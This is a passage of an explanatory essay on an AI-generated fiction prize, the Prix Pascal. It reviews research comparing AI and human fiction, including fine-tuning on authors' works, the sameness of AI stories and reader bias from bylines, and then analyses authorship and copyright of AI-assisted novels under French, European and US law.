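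Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt about the same events, without knowing where either came from, and chose the better-written one. In a separate test, they saw the original passage too and chose the excerpt closer to its style. The 28 writers served as the expert readers but never judged their own work. The general readers were another 516 people with college degrees but no special training.

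For the second part, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o separately for each of 30 living authors, training it further on that author's complete works. They split the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained the model to reproduce each passage from its summary. The training excluded the passages that the writers had to imitate.

| Share of choices that went to the AI excerpt | Ordinary prompting | After training on the author's books |
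| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The figures for ordinary prompting are calculated from the odds ratios in the paper. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports that experts' first verdict favored the human excerpt in 82.7% of cases. This result looks harsher because it counts the majority verdict of three experts on each pair, and a majority vote magnifies a preference. A single expert chose the human excerpt about 73% of the time.

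The evidence that the experts preferred the trained models' writing is much weaker than the evidence for their judgement of its style. The 58% figure has an error range of about 52% to 63% and is based on only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones.

The AI excerpts were also very cheap. Training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words would cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81, while the writers in the study would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This saving of 99.7% doesn't account for the work of turning the raw text into a publishable novel.

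### What changed the experts' minds

Chakrabarty and colleagues think the experts changed their minds because the extra training removed the habits that made the prose recognisable as AI. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from the trained models. The experts liked prompted excerpts less when the detector scored them higher, but this link largely disappeared after the training.

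The density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between the detector's score and the experts' choices, and three measured features of style together accounted for 25.4%. The experts' written reasons give some idea of what explains the rest. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, the experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, while general readers mostly said that a text flowed well or was easy to follow.

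The comparison favoured the trained models in two ways. They had learned from an author's complete works, which contained hundreds of times as much text as the instructions, while the human writers had twenty samples and whatever they remembered from their own reading. The models had also practised the exact task in the test, turning a summary into that author's prose.

The model and the writers also received the events of the passage. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write a one-page imitation of an existing author that experts slightly prefer to a talented young writer's. Under creativity, the Prix Pascal manifesto asks for an invented voice or story, which the experiment did not require.

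In interviews with 21 of the experts after they learned which texts they had chosen, many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to define writing by its process and intention rather than by the quality of the text. A Prix Pascal juror who admires a paragraph and then reads the technical file may have the same doubts.

### What people choose when they choose a passage

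The New York Times ran a larger but looser test in March 2026. It asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write its own versions of passages by well-known authors, then had readers choose between the two versions of each. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the AI text, as Chakrabarty and colleagues note. Readers split evenly on the literary passage, from Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian*, according to *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*.

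In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read doubts that people's choices in such quizzes measure quality. He cites a 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery in which people identified AI poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They seem to have noticed a difference but mistaken the simpler AI poems for human ones. Read argues that people want to prefer human writing, so they first guess which text is human and then like that one better.

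This could also explain part of the reversal among the experts. They didn't know which excerpts were AI, but they may have marked down prose that sounded like a chatbot, and stopped marking the AI excerpts down once they no longer sounded that way. It can't easily explain the 74% for style, since readers had the original passage and could check the resemblance.

Read also points out that developers train chatbots on this kind of comparison. People choose between two answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what they chose. A model should therefore do well when a reader has half a minute to judge two paragraphs, but that doesn't show whether its prose is still enjoyable after 200 pages.

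### How alike AI stories are

In an early study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more like one another, which someone reading only one of them couldn't see. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, even though it made the collection as a whole less varied.

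Newer models still tend to write similar stories. Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories of 200 to 300 words that amateur writers on Reddit had written from the same prompts. Annotators read one story and decided which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from a model, they chose another model's story over a human one 91% of the time.

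In a larger automated comparison, a human story was closer to an AI story than to another human story in 69% of cases. Thennal and Hatzel conclude that the leading models converge on a "mean" narrative. If ten people stand around the walls of a room and one stands in the middle, most of the ten are closer to the person in the middle than to most of the others. In the same way, AI stories can resemble human stories but vary less. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, did little to help.

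AI models often reuse the same details in their stories. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) covers 20,000 stories that four models generated for the study, and 88.3% of them contain at least one of eleven words, which include characters' names, places and professions. The models didn't simply copy this repetition from their training stories. For the one model whose later training data is public, only about 4% of the stories used in that training contained any of the eleven words.

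The most detailed comparison, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), uses longer stories, averaging nearly 5,000 words. A model worked out a prompt for each of 10,272 published short stories, and five recent models wrote new stories from those prompts. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five, then answered some 300 questions about each story's plot, characters, timeline and other features.

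| Feature | AI stories | Human stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The protagonist's choices resolve the plot | 69% | 46% |
| Bodily sensations convey emotion | 81% | 38% |
| The protagonist is morally ambivalent | 38% | 59% |

None of these features makes a story bad. Many good short stories have no subplot, and 52% of the human narrators explained the theme too. But the features appeared much more consistently in the models' stories. When Russell and colleagues ranked the six stories written from each prompt by how unusual their combination of features was, the human story was the most unusual 57.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% by chance. Rewriting clichés and purple prose made little difference because the plot stayed the same. An entrant who carefully polishes a model's sentences may therefore still have a very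 ordinary story.

The problem affects Chinese models as well as English-language ones. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) describes popular Chinese models repeating a plot in which a hero sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs. There doesn't seem to be a comparable study of French fiction.

### What an author can do about it

In most of these studies, a model received one prompt and nobody intervened afterwards. That is a fair test of the model but not of co-writing, where an author can reject what the model writes.

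In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, Wilkens (2026) shows that the prompt can greatly affect how varied AI-written fiction is. He had GPT-5 write first chapters of novels and compared them with 258 English-language novels that had won or been shortlisted for major prizes. He scored the average similarity within each group on a scale where 1 means identical, and the human novels scored 0.635. When he told GPT-5 only to write the first chapter of a literary novel, its chapters scored 0.682, so they were more alike than the human novels. A fuller prompt asked for originality, required a plan and included a short biography of an imaginary author, based on a real one. The chapters written with it scored 0.580, which made them more varied than the human novels.

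The size of that last gap is doubtful. Wilkens averaged his measurements over each whole human book but used a single chapter for each AI text, and averaging tends to smooth out differences. The gap between the two kinds of prompt doesn't have this problem, because both groups consist of chapters.

His result is also consistent with the findings on sameness. Chapters that GPT-5 wrote from the same biography were very alike, scoring 0.71. The variety came from the 233 biographies that Wilkens supplied. A novelist who brings a particular life, place and set of obsessions to the model may get an unusual book, but she can't expect the model to supply them. This supports the Prix Pascal organisers' view that the author's conception matters most.

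Many people who use AI to generate fiction don't want anything unusual. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Walsh, 2026) examined more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT and found that over a third involved generating fiction. The users were drawn to fan fiction, erotica, generic forms and repetition, and some asked for variations on the same story over long periods. They are entertaining themselves rather than competing for a prize, so their habits are weak evidence of what an ambitious author could do. But those habits do suggest that companies have limited commercial reason to make their models stranger.

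### Whether the quality lasts for a whole novel

A 450-word excerpt is less than 1% of a Prix Pascal manuscript. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledged that such short texts may not reflect plot, structure or character development. They added that the models of the time couldn't control these over thousands of words without human help, but they expected this to change soon.

AI systems have become better at keeping long stories consistent. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) describes a system that tracks the state of the story as it writes. It was tested on stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, the longest being twice the length of a Prix Pascal entry. Neither consistency nor writing quality got noticeably worse with length. Other systems still have trouble with long works. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a small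 model, trained on plans derived from human books, that scored better on writing quality than much larger ones but followed its prompt and its own plan less and less closely as the book went on.

However, a novel can be consistent and still be dull, and the benchmarks measure contradictions much better than they measure whether the story drags.

Hardly anyone has measured how readers respond to a complete AI novel. The AI books in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) average 49,000 words, almost exactly the Prix Pascal length, but the annotators assessed only ten books, judged each from five sampled passages, and agreed little with one another. *MultiGhostBench* (2026) takes the same approach in several languages, with two annotators per book. Readers can judge from five passages whether the prose is fluent, but not whether the ending resolves something set up in an early chapter.

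In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people rated 15 complete long-form stories, and those from the best system averaged 84.5 out of 100. All 15 came from AI systems, so nobody knows what a good human story would have scored. The study's automatic judge scored stories an average of 5.7 points higher than the readers did, which is a reason for caution about the many long-form results that depend on one model grading another.

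Sales offer some indirect evidence. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) matches 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon with their sales records. Books in which a detector found more than 25% AI text made up a large share of the catalogue and a smaller share of sales, but some sold on a commercial scale. Buyers may not have known that these novels contained AI text, since none of the books disclosed whether they did, and a sale doesn't show that the buyer finished the book.

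People in publishing tend to be less impressed. In *If you think AI can write your book*, the American publishing blogger Bransford (2026) grants that AI can have interesting ideas but says it "is not good at writing a book". He describes agents and literary magazines overwhelmed by generated submissions, and freelance editors whose clients want them to make AI novels sound human. His experience is a fair guide to submissions quickly generated with a chatbot, but a poor guide to the best an author can do with one, because an editor may never learn that a really good novel was written with AI.

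A good, complete novel with mostly AI-generated prose may already exist, but none of these studies shows that one does. A blind comparison of the Prix Pascal entries with human-written manuscripts could provide that evidence.

### The reviews of Orélien's novel

Critics and Fnac's jurors admired *C'était ça ou mourir* before the Académie Goncourt attributed most of it to an AI. If the Académie is right, a mostly generated novel satisfied hundreds of people who could read the whole book. That would be stronger evidence that AI can write good fiction than anything in the experiments.

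But Orélien denies that a model wrote it, and nobody has publicly proved otherwise. If he is telling the truth, the praise shows only that a human novelist wrote a popular book. The reviews can't establish whether a model wrote it, so they shouldn't count as evidence about AI fiction either way.

*Regarder la critique* (Mouliès, 2026) shows how a critic can handle uncertainty about who wrote a novel. Mouliès read the novel in the summer and liked its clear, fluid explanation of exile. After the accusations, he wrote that he would change nothing in his review. He also admits that the narrative structure was as smooth as it was solid, and that the book's detractors found it predictable. Readers could have made these criticisms in July, and their validity doesn't depend on who wrote the book.

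Other critics may be tempted to revise their opinions. A critic who called the prose musical in August and mechanical in October has learned nothing new about the sentences, but may have learned something about how they read.

### What the word "AI" does to a rating

*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) tested the effect of a label by keeping the text the same. Claude wrote two stories of about 200 words. Each participant read one of them, with a byline naming a human writer, a byline naming Claude, or no byline. The final sample was 254 Americans.

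The label made little difference to the ratings. On a scale of 1 to 7, the stories averaged 4.72 with the human byline, 4.52 with the AI byline and 4.37 with none, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The AI byline could have lowered ratings by about 0.6 points or raised them slightly.

Other evidence suggests that readers penalise writing they believe is by AI. Read says that people consistently favour whichever text carries a human label, even when a model wrote it. Губайловский reports in *Люди предпочитают рассказы, написанные ИИ* that the AI stories in the Villanova experiment did best when readers believed humans had written them. The average may also hide disagreement between readers. In Todasco and Cesare's sample, people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story under Claude's name than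 under a human's, while people who liked AI showed no such difference.

The byline greatly changed how much work readers imagined had gone into the story. They typically guessed 148 minutes for the human author and six for Claude. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew it was by an AI. This doesn't prove that the imagined work caused the enjoyment, since people may assume that a story they like took longer to write.

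All the preference figures from Chakrabarty and colleagues come from readers who weren't told whether a human or an AI had written the texts. The researchers say they can't tell whether the preference for AI would survive disclosure. The figures therefore don't give a publisher good reason to expect 70% of readers to choose an openly AI-generated novel over a human one.

### What this means for the Prix Pascal jury

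Every Prix Pascal entry carries the same label, so the label can't favour one entrant over another, but the technical files can. If one author describes eleven months of work with a team of agents and another describes a few weeks with an ordinary chatbot, the jurors may enjoy the first book more for that reason. This is another reason to grade the manuscripts before opening the files. A jury whose members all love AI, or all distrust it, would also be a poor guide to how other readers will respond.

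Fluent prose should count for less than it would in a contest between human writers, since it is now cheap. Suppose an entrant trains a model on the complete works of Annie Ernaux and submits a polished imitation. The home page asks for aesthetic and stylistic quality, so the book could do well. Under the manifesto it ought to fail, because an expert copy of a living author's voice is the opposite of something unexpected. (How well this would work in French is unknown. Ernaux was the only French author among the 30 in the training experiment, and the model learned from English translations.)

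Newness is harder to judge because jurors need to know what a model would have written anyway. Reading many entries helps because jurors will notice when a third novel features a lighthouse. But if five jurors divide the entries, each may read only one such novel and think the lighthouse is original. Before choosing the finalists, they should at least exchange short summaries of everything they have read.

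The seeds allow a better check. The organisers could give each finalist's seed to five models, ask each for ten stories, and see whether those stories share features of the finalist's book that the seed doesn't mention, such as a twist, a narrator or an unusual order of events. If the same twist turns up in thirty of the fifty stories, the author probably deserves little credit for it. A twist that turns up in none of them is at least not the obvious one for a model to write.

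For ten finalists this would mean 500 stories. Russell and colleagues spent about 4,400 dollars to generate and analyse more than 51,000 stories, or less than nine cents each. At that rate, the check would cost around 45 dollars. The jurors would still have to decide whether the unusual book is any good, because a model can also produce something unexpected by accident. The organisers promised to keep the losers' seeds confidential, so they would need either the finalists' permission or a model running on their own computers.

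## Who counts as the author and who owns the book

Even if the jurors could show that a twist came from the entrant and not the model, people would still disagree about who wrote the book. The Prix Pascal's organisers credit whoever conceived the book and directed the model, while Dancey-Downs thinks the prompts in the technical file will show that a machine wrote it. The two sides could agree on every fact in the file and still disagree, because they have different criteria for authorship.

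### Conception or sentences

Everyday usage supports the organisers' view, since people credit an architect with a building even though she laid none of the bricks. The opposing argument starts from the fact that an idea determines little of the finished work. As Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier (2026) point out in *Rapport de mission relatif au statut des productions de l'intelligence artificielle*, the idea of depicting the end of the world led to both Stanley Kubrick's comedy *Dr. Strangelove* and Cormac McCarthy's *The Road*, and readers don't admire McCarthy for having that idea.

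The two views differ less than they seem to, because a conception can be more or less detailed. A one-line idea fits thousands of novels, a plan of every scene fits far fewer, and a plan that specified every word would be the novel itself. Whether the person counts as the author depends on how much they had decided before the model filled in the rest.

The word "author" also covers credit for the writing, responsibility for the contents, and ownership. A president is responsible for a speech that somebody else drafted, and few people think less of the speechwriter's skill because of it. The organisers argue in the Prix Pascal manifesto that authors answer for their own decisions. This is a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't follow that authors deserve credit for the prose or can stop others from copying it.

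### Ghostwriters, film directors and the Oulipo

Ghostwriting seems to favour the organisers. A footballer talks to a journalist for twenty hours, the journalist writes the memoirs, and the footballer's name goes on the cover. But readers tolerate this mainly because they want the footballer's life and not his prose, and they would be less forgiving if he won the Goncourt. French law is also kinder to the ghostwriter than the cover is. Whoever writes the sentences is normally an author, and cannot permanently give up the right to be named. (Dumas's collaborator Maquet sued him and won money, though not his name on the novels.)

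The comparison with ghostwriting fails because a model is not a person. Using one deprives no ghostwriter of credit, so the usual moral complaint does not apply. But it also means there is no ghostwriter who owns the text and can sell it to the footballer.

Film directors are a better comparison for the organisers. A director may not write the script, act or hold the camera, but she chooses among takes much as an entrant chooses among drafts. French law presumes that she is one of the film's authors, along with the writers of the screenplay and dialogue and the composer of the music. That presumption doesn't cover the producer, who commissions the film and pays for it. An entrant who orders a novel with one prompt and accepts the result resembles the producer. The comparison with directors is also limited because a director's main decisions concern what appears on the screen, whereas an entrant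 who leaves the sentences to a model doesn't decide most of what appears on the page.

The Oulipo, a group that Raymond Queneau and François Le Lionnais founded in 1960, wrote under strict constraints. Georges Perec's *La Disparition* (1969) is a novel without the letter e. The constraint was part of the conception, but Perec still had to write every sentence, and the constraint made that harder, whereas using a model makes it easier.

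Another Oulipo procedure, S+7, comes closer to AI generation. The writer takes an existing text and replaces each noun with the seventh one after it in a dictionary. The result is hardly the writer's own prose, but anyone with the same dictionary can repeat the procedure and see exactly what it contributed. This isn't possible with a chapter written by a chatbot, because neither the entrant nor the reader can trace the thousands of small choices that produced it.

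These comparisons support a limited version of the organisers' claim. Someone who directs a model closely can deserve credit as an author for what she decided, but not the credit a human ghostwriter would have earned for writing the sentences.

### What French and European law require

French copyright law protects a text if it is original, meaning that it reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. The text's literary merit is irrelevant, and anyone may use the ideas in it.

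Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, two law academics, presented their report on 9 July 2026 to the council that advises France's culture minister on copyright. The report is not binding on courts, but it is the fullest official French account of the subject. It divides what people make with AI into "hybrid" productions, in which a person plays an active creative part, and "synthetic" ones, which a model generates without significant human intervention. Only original hybrid productions can have copyright.

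French courts have long accepted that an author need not do the physical work. Auguste Renoir, whose rheumatism had deformed his hands, designed sculptures that Richard Guino made under his supervision. The courts recognised Renoir as an author, but also Guino, because Guino had enough freedom to put something of himself into the sculptures. When a model drafts a novel, there is no second person in Guino's position. Whatever the instructions leave to the model belongs to nobody, and the person who gave them doesn't automatically acquire the rights to it.

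A more recent case is even closer to the organisers' argument. In October 2025 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, upheld a ruling on who was the author of a series of filmed interviews. It was the woman who had planned the series, chosen the questions and decided what order to ask them in. The interviewee, who had only answered, was not a co-author. Someone can therefore be the author of a work in which another person supplies many of the words. But a novelist's prompts, unlike an interviewer's questions, usually don't appear in the finished work.

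That difference matters because judges look for the author's choices in the work itself. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Mio/Konektra*, a furniture case, that an author's intentions count only if they show in the object. The Cour de cassation applied the ruling to another furniture case in April 2026 and added that judges cannot presume a choice was creative.

To apply this to AI, Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier borrow from an earlier European case on portrait photographs. The photographer could make creative choices before the shot (pose and lighting), during it (framing and angle) and afterwards (developing and retouching). Someone using a model can likewise make creative choices when planning and prompting, when steering successive drafts, or when editing and arranging the results. Choices at any one of these stages are enough if they are visible in the finished work.

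In doubtful cases, they ask whether anyone giving equally generic instructions would have received much the same kind of text. If so, the user left no personal mark on it.

German courts have begun to apply the same European standard to AI. In February 2026 a Munich court refused copyright protection for logos made with AI, although one of the prompts ran to 1,700 characters. The judges compared that prompt to a specification for a human developer, because it left the design decisions to the model. They added that copyright doesn't reward time or diligence. In April the Düsseldorf appeal court accepted that creative intervention during or after prompting could earn protection, but held that picking one result from several was not enough.

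This is awkward for organisers who count choosing among drafts as authorship. But these cases concerned images, and a novel gives its author many more chances to shape the work.

### The American position

The US Copyright Office is stricter about prompts. In its January 2025 report on copyright and AI, it concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. In its view, repeatedly revising a prompt doesn't change this, because the user still doesn't control how the system turns the idea into words. A person can still own creative changes to the output, a creative selection and arrangement of it, and any of her own writing that remains recognisable in it. This protection can be narrow, as with Elisa Shupe's registration, which doesn't cover the sentences of her novel.

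American law separates the human parts of a book from the machine parts. According to Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, judges applying European law assess the work as a whole, and all of it is protected if it meets the threshold for copyright.

Even "full" rights may not protect every page of the book. Copying infringes copyright only if it takes original elements of the work, so someone who copied three pages that the author had accepted unchanged from the model could argue that they contained nothing of hers.

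### Whether French law has settled ownership

The general rules of French law already exclude both the AI model and companies as authors, although a company can acquire rights from the people who created a work. Copyright initially belongs to the person whose creative choices are visible in the text, and nobody owns it if the text was generated without significant human choices. The organisers write in their manifesto that French law has not yet said who owns works written with AI, which is a fair summary of the practical difficulty but too sweeping.

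How much a person must contribute to count as the author remains unsettled. Sacem (2025), which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, told its members that no law or court ruling defined how much or what kind of human contribution was enough. No French court appears to have ruled since then on who owns an AI-generated text.

Some French politicians want a law on this rather than leaving it entirely to judges. *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, a National Assembly report of 1 July 2026 (Chudeau and Calvez, 2026), recommends a law stating that fully AI-generated content cannot have copyright, with hybrid works judged case by case. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier, who describe the proposal, consider new legislation unnecessary. The law would not settle the harder question of hybrid works, and both reports already agree that fully AI-generated books cannot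 have copyright.

The senators' bill on training data wouldn't help either. It came out of committee unchanged in June (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels*, 2026).

### Three entries with the same idea

Suppose three people each enter a 50,000-word novel about a village that votes to move its river. Anne types that one-line premise into a system of agents and submits the result unread. Bakary plans thirty chapters, writes 600 detailed prompts, has the model draft each chapter four times and keeps the versions he likes. He writes none of the novel's sentences himself. Cécile starts with the same one-line premise as Anne but spends eight months rewriting the model's draft by hand. She replaces 2,400 of its 3,000 sentences and moves the ending to the beginning.

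| | What the winner probably owns in France | What the winner probably owns in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anne: one line, unedited output | Nothing in the text | Nothing in the text |
| Bakary: 600 prompts, heavy selection | The novel, if his choices are visible in it; otherwise little or nothing | At most a creative selection and arrangement of the chapters, and any of his own wording that survives |
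| Cécile: draft rewritten by hand | The novel as she rewrote it | Her sentences and her arrangement, but not the sentences she left alone |

Anne's novel is clearly in the public domain from the moment the model generates it, because her idea is free for anyone to use and the model made every other choice. Anybody could reprint it, translate it or change the ending without asking her. She could own the back-cover text if she wrote it herself. The terms of service of the big chatbots usually transfer the company's rights in the output to the user, but this gives Anne no copyright in the novel because the company has none to transfer.

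Bakary is the sort of author the manifesto describes, but his ownership is the least certain. He needs to show that the book reflects his decisions, because being unique doesn't make it original. Four drafts of each of thirty chapters allow more than a billion billion different books, so nobody else would assemble his by accident, but a shuffled pack of cards is also in an order that has probably never occurred before.

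He could do so by running his prompts again. The Spanish law professor Pilar Cámara Águila gave Gemini the same detailed image prompt several times within minutes and got four very different pictures, which she compares to throwing dice. If every new draft of Bakary's chapter 7 has the river narrating in the future tense and a vote that fails by one hand, those features probably come from his instructions. He would also have to run Anne's one-line prompt several times, because a feature that also appears there may just be typical of the model. Features that recur with his prompts but not with hers are good evidence of his contribution. A judge would still have to decide whether that contribution is original expression or only ideas.

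Cécile has by far the strongest claim, although the model may have invented her plot and characters. Copyright doesn't protect a bare plot idea, and her choices are visible in nearly every paragraph. Her claim would be weaker if she had only corrected the spelling and removed contradictions, which the Munich court treats as technical work. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier give a real French example of her method. The Club des juristes, a legal think tank, had a model draft a report from a detailed plan, then revised it thoroughly. The people who did this call themselves the report's only authors.

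The law reverses the manifesto's priorities. The organisers would presumably prefer Bakary, who conceived an unusual book, while copyright lawyers would prefer Cécile, even though very little of her book was her own idea. The organisers can reasonably answer that a literary prize needn't follow copyright law, but they have also promised to try to get the winner published, and a publisher must follow that law.

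### What a publisher would be buying

A publisher pays an author chiefly for the exclusive right to sell the book. French publishing law requires the author to guarantee the peaceful and, unless the contract provides otherwise, exclusive use of the rights she sells. Publishers often ask for further guarantees. Hachette's *Reglement du Concours 2026* (2026), the rules of a manuscript contest, requires entrants to guarantee that they are the author, that the text is original and that it infringes nobody's rights.

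Anne can't honestly sign that. A publisher could still pay her for the manuscript, her name and the publicity, and make money in the first months. But if the book sold well, a rival could publish a cheaper edition without paying her or the publisher. The bigger loss might be in translation and film rights, because a foreign publisher or a producer has little reason to pay for permission it doesn't need.

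Bakary's publisher would be taking a legal risk, especially if it hoped to sell the book in America. It could offer him a smaller advance, or ask him to rewrite the book himself before publication, which would put him in a position similar to Cécile's. Rewriting would probably be the cheapest solution and might improve the novel.

All three also have to worry about other people's rights. If the model has reproduced recognisable original passages from an existing novel, the publisher can be liable for damages even if it acted in good faith. Anne hasn't read her own book, so she can't assure anyone that it contains no such passages.

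A company that wins will also have to identify the people who made the creative choices and show that it acquired their rights. If its staff only started the agents, there may be no rights to acquire.

### The technical file as evidence

French courts presume that the person named as author on a book is its author, and she doesn't have to prove the book's originality until somebody contests it. Bensamoun and Groffe-Charrier propose that anyone contesting copyright because of AI should first have to produce concrete signs that a model generated the text without decisive human involvement. Only then would the author have to explain her creative choices.

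They find this pattern in German rulings. A Frankfurt court rejected a challenge to song lyrics that was based only on an abstract probability of AI use, but a claimant in Düsseldorf lost after failing to give even an outline of the creative decisions behind his image.

By submitting the technical file, a Prix Pascal winner has already supplied some of the evidence a challenger would need. As the organisers describe it on the Prix Pascal home page, the file includes no drafts, so it could show that a model was involved without showing what the person did. Cécile's declaration might contain the same single line as Anne's and omit the eight months of rewriting.

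So Dancey-Downs is right that the file could help prove that a machine wrote the book, at least for an entry like Anne's. Bakary's 600 detailed prompts could be the best evidence that a person shaped the book. The organisers could make the form fairer by also asking for the model's first draft of one chapter and the final version of that chapter.

Copyright can't depend on submitting such records, because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids formalities of that kind. An author who deleted every draft can still use the book itself as evidence of authorship.

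Copyright doesn't cover methods, so publishing the method is less risky for the winner than it may seem. But a long, individual prompt can itself be a literary work, whatever the copyright status of the novel generated from it. The winner could therefore let others use the method and still refuse to have the prompt printed.
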